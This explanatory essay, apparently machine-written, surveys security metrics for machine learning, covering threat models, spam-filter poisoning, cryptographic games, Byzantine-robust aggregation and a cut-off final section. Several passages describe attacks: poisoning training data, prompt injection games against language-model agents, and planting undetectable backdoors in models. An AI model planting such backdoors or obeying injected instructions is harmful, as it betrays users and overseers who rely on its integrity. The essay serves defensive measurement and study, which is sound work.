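# Security metrics for machine learning: what a good one should provide, and whether one can be enough

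## What a security metric for a learning system has to do

A security metric for a machine-learning system measures how well the system withstands a stated class of attackers. Such a system infers its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. People use these systems for many jobs where someone has a reason to make them fail, such as filtering spam, spotting network intruders and catching viruses. Engineers have good measures of how accurate the systems are in ordinary use, but measures of how well they resist attack are much less settled. Researchers have borrowed some from cryptography, distributed computing and learning theory, and have developed others specifically for learning systems.

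To build a spam filter, for example, developers start with a few thousand emails that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm uses this training set to produce a rule, called the trained model. In a simple filter, the rule consists of a spam score for each word and a way of combining the scores. The filter then applies the rule to mail as it arrives. Many filters also retrain periodically on the new mail, so training and use alternate.

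To find out how good the rule is, the developers hold back some of the sorted mail, run the filter on it and measure the share it gets right. This test accuracy estimates the model's risk, which is its expected loss on new data from the distribution it will encounter. The estimate is good as long as future mail resembles the mail in the test set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and regard coping with its failure as the central problem of secure learning.

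An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that future inputs will resemble the test data. Suppose a spam filter classifies 99.9% of the test mail correctly, and its errors include a sales pitch with one odd wording that barely affects the average. A spammer who finds that wording will use it in every message, and the filter's accuracy on that spammer's mail will be zero.

An attacker who can reach the training data can do more damage. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested this on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. He added about a hundred attack emails to a training set of 10,000 messages and filled them with words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The filter trained on these emails as spam, so it raised the spam score of every ordinary word in them and misclassified 19% of legitimate mail. An optimal version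 of the attack, which a real spammer would find harder to carry out, raised the figure above 95%. In both cases the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, and a test score from before the attack would not have shown the damage.

### Threat models

"Secure" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model usually includes an attack budget, which is a limit on, for example, the number of training records the attacker can corrupt, the size of a change to an input, the number of queries to the filter or the amount of money spent. Barreno and his co-authors at Berkeley assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm. When unsure, they prefer to overestimate the attacker's ability rather than underestimate it, as is common in computer security.

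In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed sorting attacks along three axes: influence, security violation and specificity. Their scheme, which they extended in 2010, is still a convenient way to write down a threat model.

Influence is whether the attacker can affect training. Poisoning attacks, called "causative" in the Berkeley papers, alter the data or updates from which a model learns. The papers' other category, "exploratory", covers attacks that exploit the finished model without affecting its training. The typical case is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the trained model mishandles it.

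The violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get hostile input through, from availability attacks, which stop legitimate use. In 2006 the group defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, but in 2010 they tied it mainly to false alarms. Measuring availability therefore means counting all errors under the older definition and lost legitimate mail under the newer one.

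For the spam filter, Barreno and colleagues give an example of each combination:

- Poisoning against integrity: before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless emails that contain the campaign's words in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, and it learns that those words are innocent.
- Poisoning against availability: the spammer mixes ordinary words into spam, as in the SpamBayes experiment, and the filter starts to block normal mail.
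- Evasion against integrity: the spammer misspells the telltale words or swaps them for rarer synonyms.
- An exploratory attack on availability: the spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run. Bounces and angry replies then bury the victim's inbox, and none of them is spam.

Attacks range in specificity from those on a single input to those on any input that proves vulnerable. Nelson's "focused" attack on SpamBayes aimed to make the filter block one particular legitimate email. It changed the filter's classification of that email virtually every time when the attacker knew only 30% of the words in it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a more recent example of a business that plants fake likes and comments on a social network to promote its content to chosen users, without seeking to disrupt the system as a whole. A metric averaged over all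 users could easily miss such an attack.

Neither paper includes privacy on its violation axis, though people now commonly list it with the other two violations. Barreno and colleagues do note in the 2006 paper that someone who knows a model's decision boundary may be able to infer confidential facts about its training set. The group's 2019 textbook, *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues), lists algorithms with proven privacy for training data among its main contributions. In a privacy attack on a spam filter trained on private correspondence, the attacker would try to learn from the filter's behaviour what somebody's mail contained.

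The 2010 paper also turns the scheme into a game, and the game makes it easy to see what test accuracy leaves out. In the version for exploratory attacks, the defender commits to a learning procedure H and the attacker to a procedure A. A training set X comes from a distribution P_T, and training on it yields the model f = H(X). The attacker's procedure takes whatever the attacker can see of X and f and returns a new distribution, P_E = A(X, f), which supplies the evaluation data E. The defender then pays

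total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over all pairs (x, y) in E,

where C is the cost of giving input x the label f(x) when the true label is y. In the poisoning version the attacker has a say in P_T as well. Test accuracy corresponds to setting P_E equal to P_T and leaving the attacker out. The other two axes shape C: an integrity attack puts the high costs on spam that gets through, and a targeted attack puts them on a handful of messages.

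### Comparison, guarantee, suitability

Now imagine someone who has to buy a spam filter for a company. What would this person want a security metric to provide?

People choosing between two spam filters may want to know which would lose less of their mail if spammers got at the training data. A metric supports such comparisons between algorithms if people can calculate the same quantity for each one under the same threat model and attack budget. Barreno and colleagues expected different algorithms to degrade differently as the attacker's share of the training data grows, and they wanted a way to measure this so that designers could choose between learners. Nelson compared two detectors of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. One used principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main patterns in data. It missed 3.67% of attacks at first, and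 28% after an attacker had poisoned its training data with enough junk traffic to raise the load on the network's links by 10%. The other detector, Antidote, used a more robust variant of the technique. It did slightly worse on clean traffic but missed about half as many attacks under poisoning, so a buyer who saw only the clean figures would have chosen the detector that was more vulnerable to poisoning.

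The buyer might also ask, "If a spammer controls at most 1% of the training messages, what is the most mail we can lose, whatever he does?" Answering this requires a guarantee, which is a proven bound that holds for every attacker within the threat model.

The 2006 paper contains a small one that is worth working through. The detector in it treats each event as a point in space. It draws a sphere of fixed radius R around the mean of its training data, raises an alarm for anything outside, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept some distant point feeds it data on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of that point. If the detector already holds n points, one more at the edge drags the mean by R/(n + 1), so each attack point achieves a little less than the one before. Adding up these steps from a start of N honest points gives a lower limit on M, the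 number of attack points needed to move the sphere by D radii:

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 honest points, shifting the detector by one radius takes at least about 1,700 attack points, and shifting it by three radii takes about 19,000. The bound assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and controls all new data, so a cleverer attack could not succeed with fewer points. But it applies only to one deliberately naive detector, which the group offered as an illustration, not for deployment.

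So the buyer also needs to know whether the filter is good enough for the company's own mail and the spammers it attracts. A metric shows this if the buyer can match its threat model to the real situation and its value to a harm the company cares about. Suppose the threat model limits the attacker to controlling 1% of the training data. For a public mailbox whose filter retrains automatically on everything it receives, that is about a hundred emails, which any spammer can send. If staff label the training mail by hand, the attacker cannot choose the labels, which rules out some poisoning attacks.

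Suitability also depends on a defence's drawbacks. Nelson built one for SpamBayes that discards any training message that harms a test filter's performance too much, and it removed every variant of the word-list attack that he tried. It also made the filter slightly worse at recognising legitimate mail, needed a lot of computation and could slow the learning of new kinds of spam. Some buyers should accept these drawbacks, but the attack results alone aren't enough to tell which.

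Metrics, benchmarks and guarantees are different things. A metric is a quantity, such as the largest share of legitimate mail that a filter can lose when an attacker controls 1% of its training data. A benchmark is a fixed collection of data and attacks on which anyone can test a filter. A typical benchmark result is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. When the metric is a worst case, a benchmark can give only a lower bound, because a successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A guarantee gives an upper bound, a proof that the worst case is no worse than some limit. The lower bound can be far below the true worst case. Testing SpamBayes with only the Usenet word list would have put the loss at 19%, but the optimal attack took it past 95%.

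Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a talk on guarantees in machine learning, objects to security testing on this ground. He argues that attacking one's own system helps catch bugs and bad assumptions but gives no bound, because it assumes that no attacker will ever be better than the tester. The Berkeley group had made much the same point twenty years earlier, warning that rating an algorithm by its performance under one type of attack would start an arms race in which attackers devised whatever the evaluation had left out. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and a fixed benchmark cannot include adaptive attacks that nobody has designed yet.

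Proofs are limited too, because they hold only within the threat model. According to the *Final Report 2008 Berkeley SoS Workshop* (2008), a metric reduces a complex system to a single value, and any assumption built into it is a potential vulnerability. That seems right for a theorem's assumptions as much as for a benchmark's, and it is one reason to doubt that a single number will ever be enough.

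### Where the demand came from

The research directions listed at the end of the 2006 paper included security proofs and quantitative measurement, which would let people compare the security of learning algorithms. Two years later, in *Open problems in the security of learning*, Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) put bounds on adversarial influence first on their agenda. They wanted to establish what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system. They also wanted to know how much each capability helps the attacker, since his success depends heavily on the information and influence he has. This is close to asking for a security metric that is a function of the threat model.

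In September 2012 about thirty researchers from machine learning and computer security met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science workshops. They were uneasy about using learning in security products at all. The meeting's summary, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), records that they saw a need for "a proper characterization of a security objective for learning" and for benchmarks to assess an algorithm's security. It makes sense to settle the objective first, since a benchmark without an agreed objective measures whatever its designers happened to think of. In the manifesto that followed, also titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) observed that there had been little research on learning techniques with provable robustness and listed new formal approaches with provable guarantees among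 the open problems.

Formal models have since multiplied, but the complaint remains. *Secure PAC Learning* (2025) starts from the standard theory of when a learner's results carry over from a sample to the population, which precisely defines accuracy, confidence and sample size. According to the paper, existing security tools rarely allow anyone to define and analyse security as precisely.

Szyller wants a strong guarantee to have four properties. It should be composable, so that engineers can combine guarantees across a whole pipeline; quantifiable, so that they can adjust settings to reach a desired level; verifiable, by which he means formally defined; and auditable, so that somebody can check that it is correct. He places current methods on a spectrum from empirical (based on testing) through statistical to formal, with most work on robustness at the empirical end and cryptography at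 the formal end.

His list only partly overlaps with the buyer's three questions. "Verifiable" is a precondition for any guarantee on performance under attack. "Quantifiable" helps with comparison, though only where two methods express their level in the same unit, and with suitability, because the buyer can choose the level. The buyer's questions don't cover the other two requirements. "Auditable" concerns whether the filter running on the company's server is the one the theorem describes, and "composable" matters in practice because a spam filter is usually one part of a larger mail system. None of the four requirements ensures that the guarantee covers the right attacker. A filter could have a formal, adjustable and independently checked bound on evasion by misspelled words and still be a poor purchase for a company whose spammers poison the training data.

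## Cryptographic security: the attacker's advantage in a defined game

Cryptography is at the formal end of Szyller's spectrum because of how cryptographers define security. They describe a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system honestly, and they measure how much more often the attacker wins than someone who guesses. The definition covers every attacker with a given amount of time, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet. Several groups have tried to develop the same kind of definition for learning systems.

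### The chosen-plaintext game

Encryption should stop an eavesdropper from reading messages, but that leaves a lot open. Does a scheme fail if she can read half of a message, or can only tell that it starts with "Dear Bob"? If she already knows that a message to a stockbroker is either BUY! or SELL, a single bit is all she needs. CS 161's *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a textbook chapter from Berkeley, deals with such cases through a standard game called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA:

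1. The attacker, Eve, chooses two messages of the same length, M₀ and M₁, and sends them to the challenger, Alice, who holds a secret key.
2. Alice flips a fair coin to pick a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1. She encrypts M_b and sends Eve the result.
3. Eve sends Alice more messages of her own choice, and Alice returns each one encrypted with the same key.
4. Eve guesses b and wins if she is right.

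Because Eve picks the two messages, the game covers BUY! and SELL along with every other pair. In step 3, she can ask for the encryption of M₀ again. If a scheme always encrypts a message in the same way, she can compare the answer with what she received in step 2 and win every time. This rules out using AES, the most common block cipher, on its own. A block cipher is a function that scrambles a fixed-length block of bits under a key.

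The two messages must be the same length because cryptographers let encryption schemes reveal a message's length. Hiding it would be impractical, since even a one-bit message would have to be padded to the size of the longest.

Eve can win half the time by tossing a coin of her own, and only what she achieves beyond that counts. Lecture notes from Purdue University define her advantage as

advantage = |Pr[Eve wins] − 1/2|.

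If Eve is right 75% of the time, her advantage is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she is right 25% of the time, since she could reverse her answers. Wu's course handout *Cryptographic Definitions* instead defines advantage as the difference between the probability that Eve answers 1 when b = 0 and the probability that she answers 1 when b = 1. That figure is exactly twice as large, so it helps to check which convention an author uses.

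### Time limits and bits of security

With unlimited time, Eve could try every key. The one-time pad is secure even then, but its key must be as long as the message and can be used only once. For more practical ciphers, the definition has to limit her running time.

The usual limit is that Eve's running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter λ, such as λ³, where λ is typically the key length in bits. A scheme is secure if every such attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λ^c for every c. This definition reflects an asymmetry in Alice's favour, since one more bit of key adds almost no work for Alice but doubles the number of keys Eve has to search.

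But the definition only describes what happens as λ grows, and someone buying a product with a 128-bit key wants figures for 128 bits. For that, cryptographers state the time, the number of queries and the largest possible advantage explicitly. Suppose Eve tries 2^40 keys, which is about a trillion and takes 18 minutes at a billion keys a second. Her chance of hitting the right one is

2^40 / 2^128 = 2^−88,

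or about 3 in 10^27. If she misses, she tosses a coin, so her advantage in the game is half of this, 2^−89. Trying all the keys at the same speed would take her about 10^22 years.

Dividing the attacker's work by her chance of success measures how much work it takes to break the scheme. Here it is 2^40 / 2^−88 = 2^128, and it would be the same for any other number of guesses. The exponent is the scheme's "bits of security", which lets us compare very different schemes. For example, a signature scheme built on different mathematics might have a 2,000-bit key and a best known attack that takes 2^112 steps. It would have 112 bits of security, so breaking the cipher would take 65,536 times as much work, even though the cipher's key is far shorter.

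These ratings usually come from the best known attack, so a better attack would lower them. Any security test has this weakness.

### Proof by reduction

Because cryptographers can rarely prove outright that no efficient attack on a scheme exists, they prove that anyone who could break it efficiently could also solve a problem that no one has yet solved efficiently.

Wu describes counter mode, a common way to encrypt with a block cipher. Alice picks a random starting number and runs it and the numbers after it through the cipher. She then flips each bit of the message where the resulting stream of bits has a 1. The hard problem here is to tell the cipher with a random key from a truly random function. A solver gets a sealed box containing one of the two and may feed it any inputs before deciding which it is.

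Suppose Eve can win the chosen-plaintext game against counter mode 60% of the time. The solver plays Alice's part, flips a coin for b, and encrypts everything with the box in place of the cipher. It answers "cipher" if Eve guesses b correctly and "random" if she doesn't. When the box contains the cipher, Eve is playing her usual game, so she is right 60% of the time. When it contains a random function, the stream is random noise, so she is right half the time, apart from a tiny effect when two streams happen to overlap. The solver therefore answers "cipher" noticeably more often when the box contains the cipher. So if no efficient method can tell the boxes apart, no efficient Eve can win 60% of her games.

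All of this depends on AES being indistinguishable from random, which CS 161 notes that nobody has proved. People believe it because the best known attack is still to try every key. The reduction limits the doubt to this one assumption, which many people have studied, so they don't have to examine every scheme built on AES from scratch.

### The buyer's questions, put to a cipher

Cryptography allows very good comparisons between schemes, at least when they face the same game. Its guarantees are about as strong as any in computer security, but they hold only if the assumption behind them is true and the programmers made no mistakes. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that a single programming error can make even the most secure system completely insecure, and that unit tests will not reveal it. Szyller, who holds cryptography up as a gold standard,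 notes that it still needs audits, formal verification and work on side channels (leaks through, for example, timing).

Whether the metric is suitable depends on choosing the right game. If Eve intercepts a payment order encrypted in counter mode, she can flip a bit of the amount by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext, and security against chosen-plaintext attacks doesn't prevent this. Wu's handout has a stricter game, for chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which Eve may also ask for decryptions of anything except the ciphertexts Alice gave her. She flips one bit of the challenge, asks for its decryption, receives M_b with one bit changed, and wins every time. Her advantage against the same scheme is therefore negligible in the chosen-plaintext game and as large as possible in the chosen-ciphertext game.

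In unforgeability games, the attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. A bank needs protection against forgery at least as much as it needs secrecy. All of Wu's secrecy games let message lengths leak, which matters to a customer whose message lengths reveal information.

### What a classifier lacks

A spam filter differs from a cipher in ways that make these definitions hard to copy.

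Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A classifier often has no key, so any secret it has is the rule itself, and an attacker who obtains the rule can spend as long as they like searching it for mistakes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies attackers who prepare their inputs on a substitute model, and reports that disclosing even whether the target model has a defence can help them. It measures the harm disclosure does to the defender by comparing a game in which both sides move at once with one in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move.

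A cipher also has an exact specification: decrypting an encrypted message must return that message, with probability 1, for every key. But no formula determines whether an email is spam, and the labels in a test set are people's judgments. The problem is worse for systems that answer questions, because no algorithm can define either correctness or usefulness for them, as Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) hold in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. For example, an assistant asked for the user's next meeting could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

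A useful game also has to separate the errors the attacker causes from those the filter makes anyway. If a filter misclassifies 1% of honest mail without any attack, an attacker who could win by pointing to any error would win almost immediately.

### A random ensemble with a security proof

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, gave a classifier something like a key. Their system sorts inputs into N classes, such as ten kinds of object in a photo. It consists of M simple classifiers, each of which learns to split the classes into two groups. For each classifier, separate coin flips that the attacker never sees decide which group each class goes into. Each class therefore has M group labels, which form its codeword. Given a photo, the system finds the class whose codeword is nearest to the M classifiers' answers. If fewer than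 rM answers differ from that codeword, where r is a small threshold, the system outputs that class. Otherwise it abstains.

The attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm but sees only the final label. The codewords of two classes differ in about half their positions, so to get a cat labeled as a dog, the attacker has to change the answers of the members at those positions.

The paper's "security challenge" begins with a photo x that the ensemble F classifies correctly, so ordinary errors don't count. The attacker submits Q queries, all chosen in advance, and receives their labels. He then returns a permitted change ρ, for example one that alters each pixel only slightly. He solves the challenge with accuracy ε if, over the hidden coin flips,

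Pr[F(x + ρ) is neither F(x) nor "abstain"] > ε.

In the challenge for a single member, the attacker can make no queries and knows only that the photo's true class and his target class are in different groups. He must find a change that flips the member's answer with probability above 1 − δ, where δ is his failure rate.

The theorem is a reduction from one challenge to the other. Anyone who can solve the ensemble's challenge can also solve a member's, with a failure rate of

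δ < 2(r + √(ln(1/ε) / 2M)).

To do so, the attacker takes the single member he was given, trains M − 1 others from the public data, and attacks the resulting ensemble. He can't query the given member, but one vote rarely changes the ensemble's label, so he can almost always work out the label from the other members. The chance that this fails shrinks exponentially as M grows.

Read the other way, the theorem gives a guarantee. If every permitted change fails to flip a random member at least a share δ of the time, and δ is larger than 2r, then the attacker's accuracy is below

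exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With δ = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this limit is about 0.7% for 1,000 members and about 2 in a billion for 4,000. The proof treats one wrong class at a time, so with ten classes the true limits could be up to nine times higher. Even so, an attack that is modestly weak against each member faces a very strong defence overall.

The difficulty is the assumption that, for every c > 0, no permitted change flips a member's output with probability above 1 − 1/N^c once the number of classes N is large enough. N serves as the security parameter, and ten is a very small value for it. The attacker already knows two of a member's ten coin flips, which leaves 256 possible groupings. He could train a classifier for each grouping and look for a change that flips nearly all of them.

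Shi and colleagues did not try this. They tested the assumption with 40 members and two attacks computed on a standard model, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. This is far less scrutiny than AES has had. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but many photos were easy to alter so that they were classified as "frog". The members seem to have learned to detect frogs whichever group the frogs were in.

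The theorem also covers only a single round of queries. The ensemble did well in an experiment with ten rounds, but no proof covers that case, and the threat model excludes attacks that make tens of thousands of queries, each depending on the last answer. The value of r also has to exceed the members' normal error rate, or the ensemble will abstain too often. Less accurate members therefore require a higher r, which weakens the bound, so the scheme combines badly with training methods that make models more robust but less accurate.

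### Errors that exist but are hard to find

Most proofs of robustness show that no harmful input exists within the attack budget. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee, under which harmful inputs may exist but nobody can find them in reasonable time.

In their game the challenger trains a classifier, draws a fresh example and gives it to the attacker with its true label. The attacker may query the classifier and draw further examples. He returns an altered input, and he wins if it is within his budget of b changes and the classifier gives it a wrong label without detecting the tampering. He may also return the example unchanged, in which case he wins whenever the classifier errs by itself. A learner is computationally robust with risk R if, for every attacker of polynomial size,

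Pr[attacker wins] ≤ R(n) + negl(n),

where n sets the length of the input and negl(n) is a negligible quantity. R replaces the one half of the encryption game, and it can never be lower than the classifier's ordinary risk.

To show that time limits can matter, Garg and colleagues built a task around digital signatures. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check with the matching public key. They take any classification task and attach a signature and a public key to every input. The public key is encoded with an error-correcting code, so replacing it would take more changes than the budget allows. The classifier checks the signature first and reports tampering if it is invalid.

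An attacker who alters the content now needs a new signature, which he can't compute efficiently. By the theorem, the risk from efficient attackers is at most the original classifier's ordinary risk plus a negligible amount, even when they may change a constant fraction of the input. An attacker with unlimited time could find the signature by exhaustive search. Because the signature is short, he would need to change only slightly more of the input than before to do as much damage as he could to the original classifier. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse: if efficient and unlimited attackers differ in this way, then the kind of hard problems that cryptography relies on must exist.

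Photos of road signs don't come with signatures, though, and the paper leaves open whether natural tasks can have this sort of robustness. The approach looks unpromising for spam, because a signature shows that nobody has changed a message since its author signed it, and the spammer is the author. He can sign whatever he writes, and he isn't limited to making small changes to someone else's mail.

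### Games for language models

Recent definitions mostly concern systems built on language models, including agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. Villa and colleagues deal with ordinary errors by subtracting them. If a system gives an acceptable result with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then

advantage = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

An assistant that works 98% of the time and fails in 30% of attacked runs gives the attacker an advantage of 0.28. A composition theorem covers a system in which one model proposes answers and another filters them. If each part is secure for its own requirement, the combination is secure for both, but the theorem as stated does not quantify the combined advantage.

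Their game depends on a function φ that decides whether a result is acceptable, and they don't claim that anyone can write φ down. Garg and colleagues point out that the challenger in their own game can be an efficient program, so anyone who claims an attack can prove it by playing. But nobody can prove an attack this way when φ stands for human judgement.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using random markers. In one of its games, a hidden bit decides whether the model receives a harmless document or one with a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in text that the model reads. The instruction asks the model to output a marker of λ random bits, which a program can then look for. A model that has never seen the marker would produce it with probability 2^−λ, so the baseline is negligible again. But the results come from testing particular attacks, so they are only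 lower bounds on the attacker's advantage.

Another way to manage without a specification is to compare the agent with a reference system that people already accept. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference could also leak. In the paper's example, the reference takes one guess at a secret and replies whether it was right, while an injection makes the agent send the secret itself. The agent still passes, because for any two secrets, some guess would let the attacker tell them apart using the reference too. A stricter version fixes the attacker's input to the reference before anyone chooses the secrets. The agent then fails, because one fixed guess separates only one secret from the rest.

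The standard definitions work best where the part that needs protection is itself cryptographic. For example, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) bounds the chance that an efficient attacker can pass off another model's answer as the promised model's. That helps with Szyller's demand for auditable guarantees, but the promised model can still be bad even when it is run faithfully. Differential privacy, a guarantee for training data, also grew out of the game-based approach.

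### Flaws that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant certain flaws in it that no efficient test can find.

A sound model and one with a planted flaw can therefore get practically the same score on any metric estimated by testing, even though whoever planted the flaw can make the second model fail at will. Running more tests doesn't help, because the theorem covers every test that finishes in reasonable time. A good score is thus no evidence that the supplier hasn't planted a flaw, and a buyer who includes the supplier in the threat model needs some other assurance, such as control over the training.

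The result does not extend to every attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker wants the model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule, without any efficient defender being able to reconstruct that rule. Kaneko proves that this is impossible. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training procedure. Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it rested on a hard cryptographic problem.

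The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, and may have none until after an incident. The proof is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that one exists. But the proof makes a model's source relevant to what testing can achieve. A company that trains its own spam filter on mail from outsiders may face Kaneko's attacker, while one that buys a finished filter from a stranger may face the attacker in the 2022 theorem.

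## Tolerating a fixed number of faulty participants: the Byzantine model

Cryptographers assume a limit on how long an attacker can compute. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of systems of many machines, usually assume a limit on how many machines the attacker controls. Those machines may do anything, including crash, send nonsense or conspire to do as much damage as possible. Such faults are called Byzantine, and researchers measure a system's security by the largest number of faulty machines it can survive, usually written f.

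The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which poses a puzzle about an army besieging a city. A commander sends each of his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

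With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander orders him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

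Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes his order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and compare the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

In general, n generals can cope with f traitors only if

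n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four machines can tolerate one faulty machine, and seven can tolerate two. Six can't tolerate two, because then three machines could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one faulty machine, which is impossible. Approximate agreement requires just as many machines. Lamport and colleagues, who describe the machines as generals, show that the bound is the same if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

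If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, Lieutenant 2 can't misreport the order he received, and the problem has a solution for any number of traitors. The number of faults a group of machines can survive therefore depends on the threat model as well as on the machines.

### From generals to averages

Statisticians have a similar measure for estimates, called the breakdown point. It is the smallest share of the data that someone has to corrupt to move the estimate as far as they like.

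Suppose five machines report the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1000, and the last machine is faulty. The mean is 200.8, and the faulty machine could make it anything by reporting a different number. The median is 1.0, and an attacker would need to control three of the five machines to move it arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is thus 1/n for the mean and about 1/2 for the median.

The Byzantine model matters for machine learning because developers often spread training over many machines. A central server sends the current model to n workers. Each worker uses its own data to compute a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each parameter, and returns it. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model to reduce the error, and starts another round. In federated learning, the workers are phones, hospitals or other data holders that keep their data and send only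 these updates.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one faulty worker can defeat any rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of all the updates, including the average. An attacker who controls that worker and knows the other updates can calculate what to send. In the example, the honest values add up to 4.0, so the attacker can make the average −5 by sending −29.

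The server needs a more robust way to combine updates, and it may be able to tolerate more faults than the generals could. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and that workers report only to it, so no worker can send conflicting reports to different machines. These assumptions raise the limit from just under a third of the machines to just under half.

### Krum

With many parameters, each update is a point in a space of many dimensions. The server could use the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works against one attacker but not against two. Suppose five honest workers send 1, one attacker sends 6,001 and another sends 1,001. The average of all seven values is 1,001. The value nearest the average has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server uses the second attacker's value.

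The server could instead look for the most tightly clustered group of n − f updates, but with 30 workers and 10 possible attackers it would have to check about 30 million groups. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a cheaper rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances to get the update's score.
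3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others for that round.

With the five values from before and f = 1, each update's score depends only on its two nearest neighbours. The updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the update of 1000 scores about two million, so the server uses 1.0. In the example with two attackers, the honest updates score zero, so the attackers' trick fails.

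Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it needs at least five workers to tolerate one attacker and at least 23 to tolerate ten. The server may still choose an attacker's update, but that update can't be very far from the honest ones, because the condition ensures that some of its nearest neighbours are honest and its score can't be higher than an honest update's.

The guarantee is called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. If g is the true gradient and F is the server's choice, the main requirement is that

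⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0,

where α is an angle below 90 degrees. In other words, the choice must on average point roughly the same way as the true gradient, so that the model's error falls. A second requirement limits how widely the choice can vary.

Krum has this property only if the honest workers' estimates are accurate enough. With ten workers, two of them attackers, an honest estimate's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so this condition eventually fails. Workers can delay that by using more data for each estimate.

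The published version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), added experiments, including one in which attackers with a good estimate of the gradient sent its opposite, multiplied by a large factor. Averaging failed under this attack, but Krum did not.

But reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), raised some fair objections. One noted that Krum did much worse than averaging when there were no attackers, and did better only once a third of the workers were faulty. The datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and Spambase (4,601 emails), were also small enough for one computer. So the experiments showed that Krum could withstand crude attacks on problems that didn't need distributed training, but that it lost noticeable accuracy in doing so.

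### Measuring how far an attacker can move the result

Counting survivable faults says little about how much damage they do. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a finer measure called (f, κ)-robustness. Let F be the rule for combining updates x₁, …, xₙ. For any group S of n − f updates, let x̄_S be the group's average. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every such group,

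‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S.

The left side is the squared error if S is the honest group, and the right side is κ times the variance within that group. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server can't identify the honest one.

For example, a trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Applied to 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1000, it gives 1.033, while the honest average is 1.0. The squared error is about 0.0011 and the honest variance is 0.005, so the ratio is 0.22. κ must be at least the largest ratio an attacker could cause.

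No rule can have a κ below

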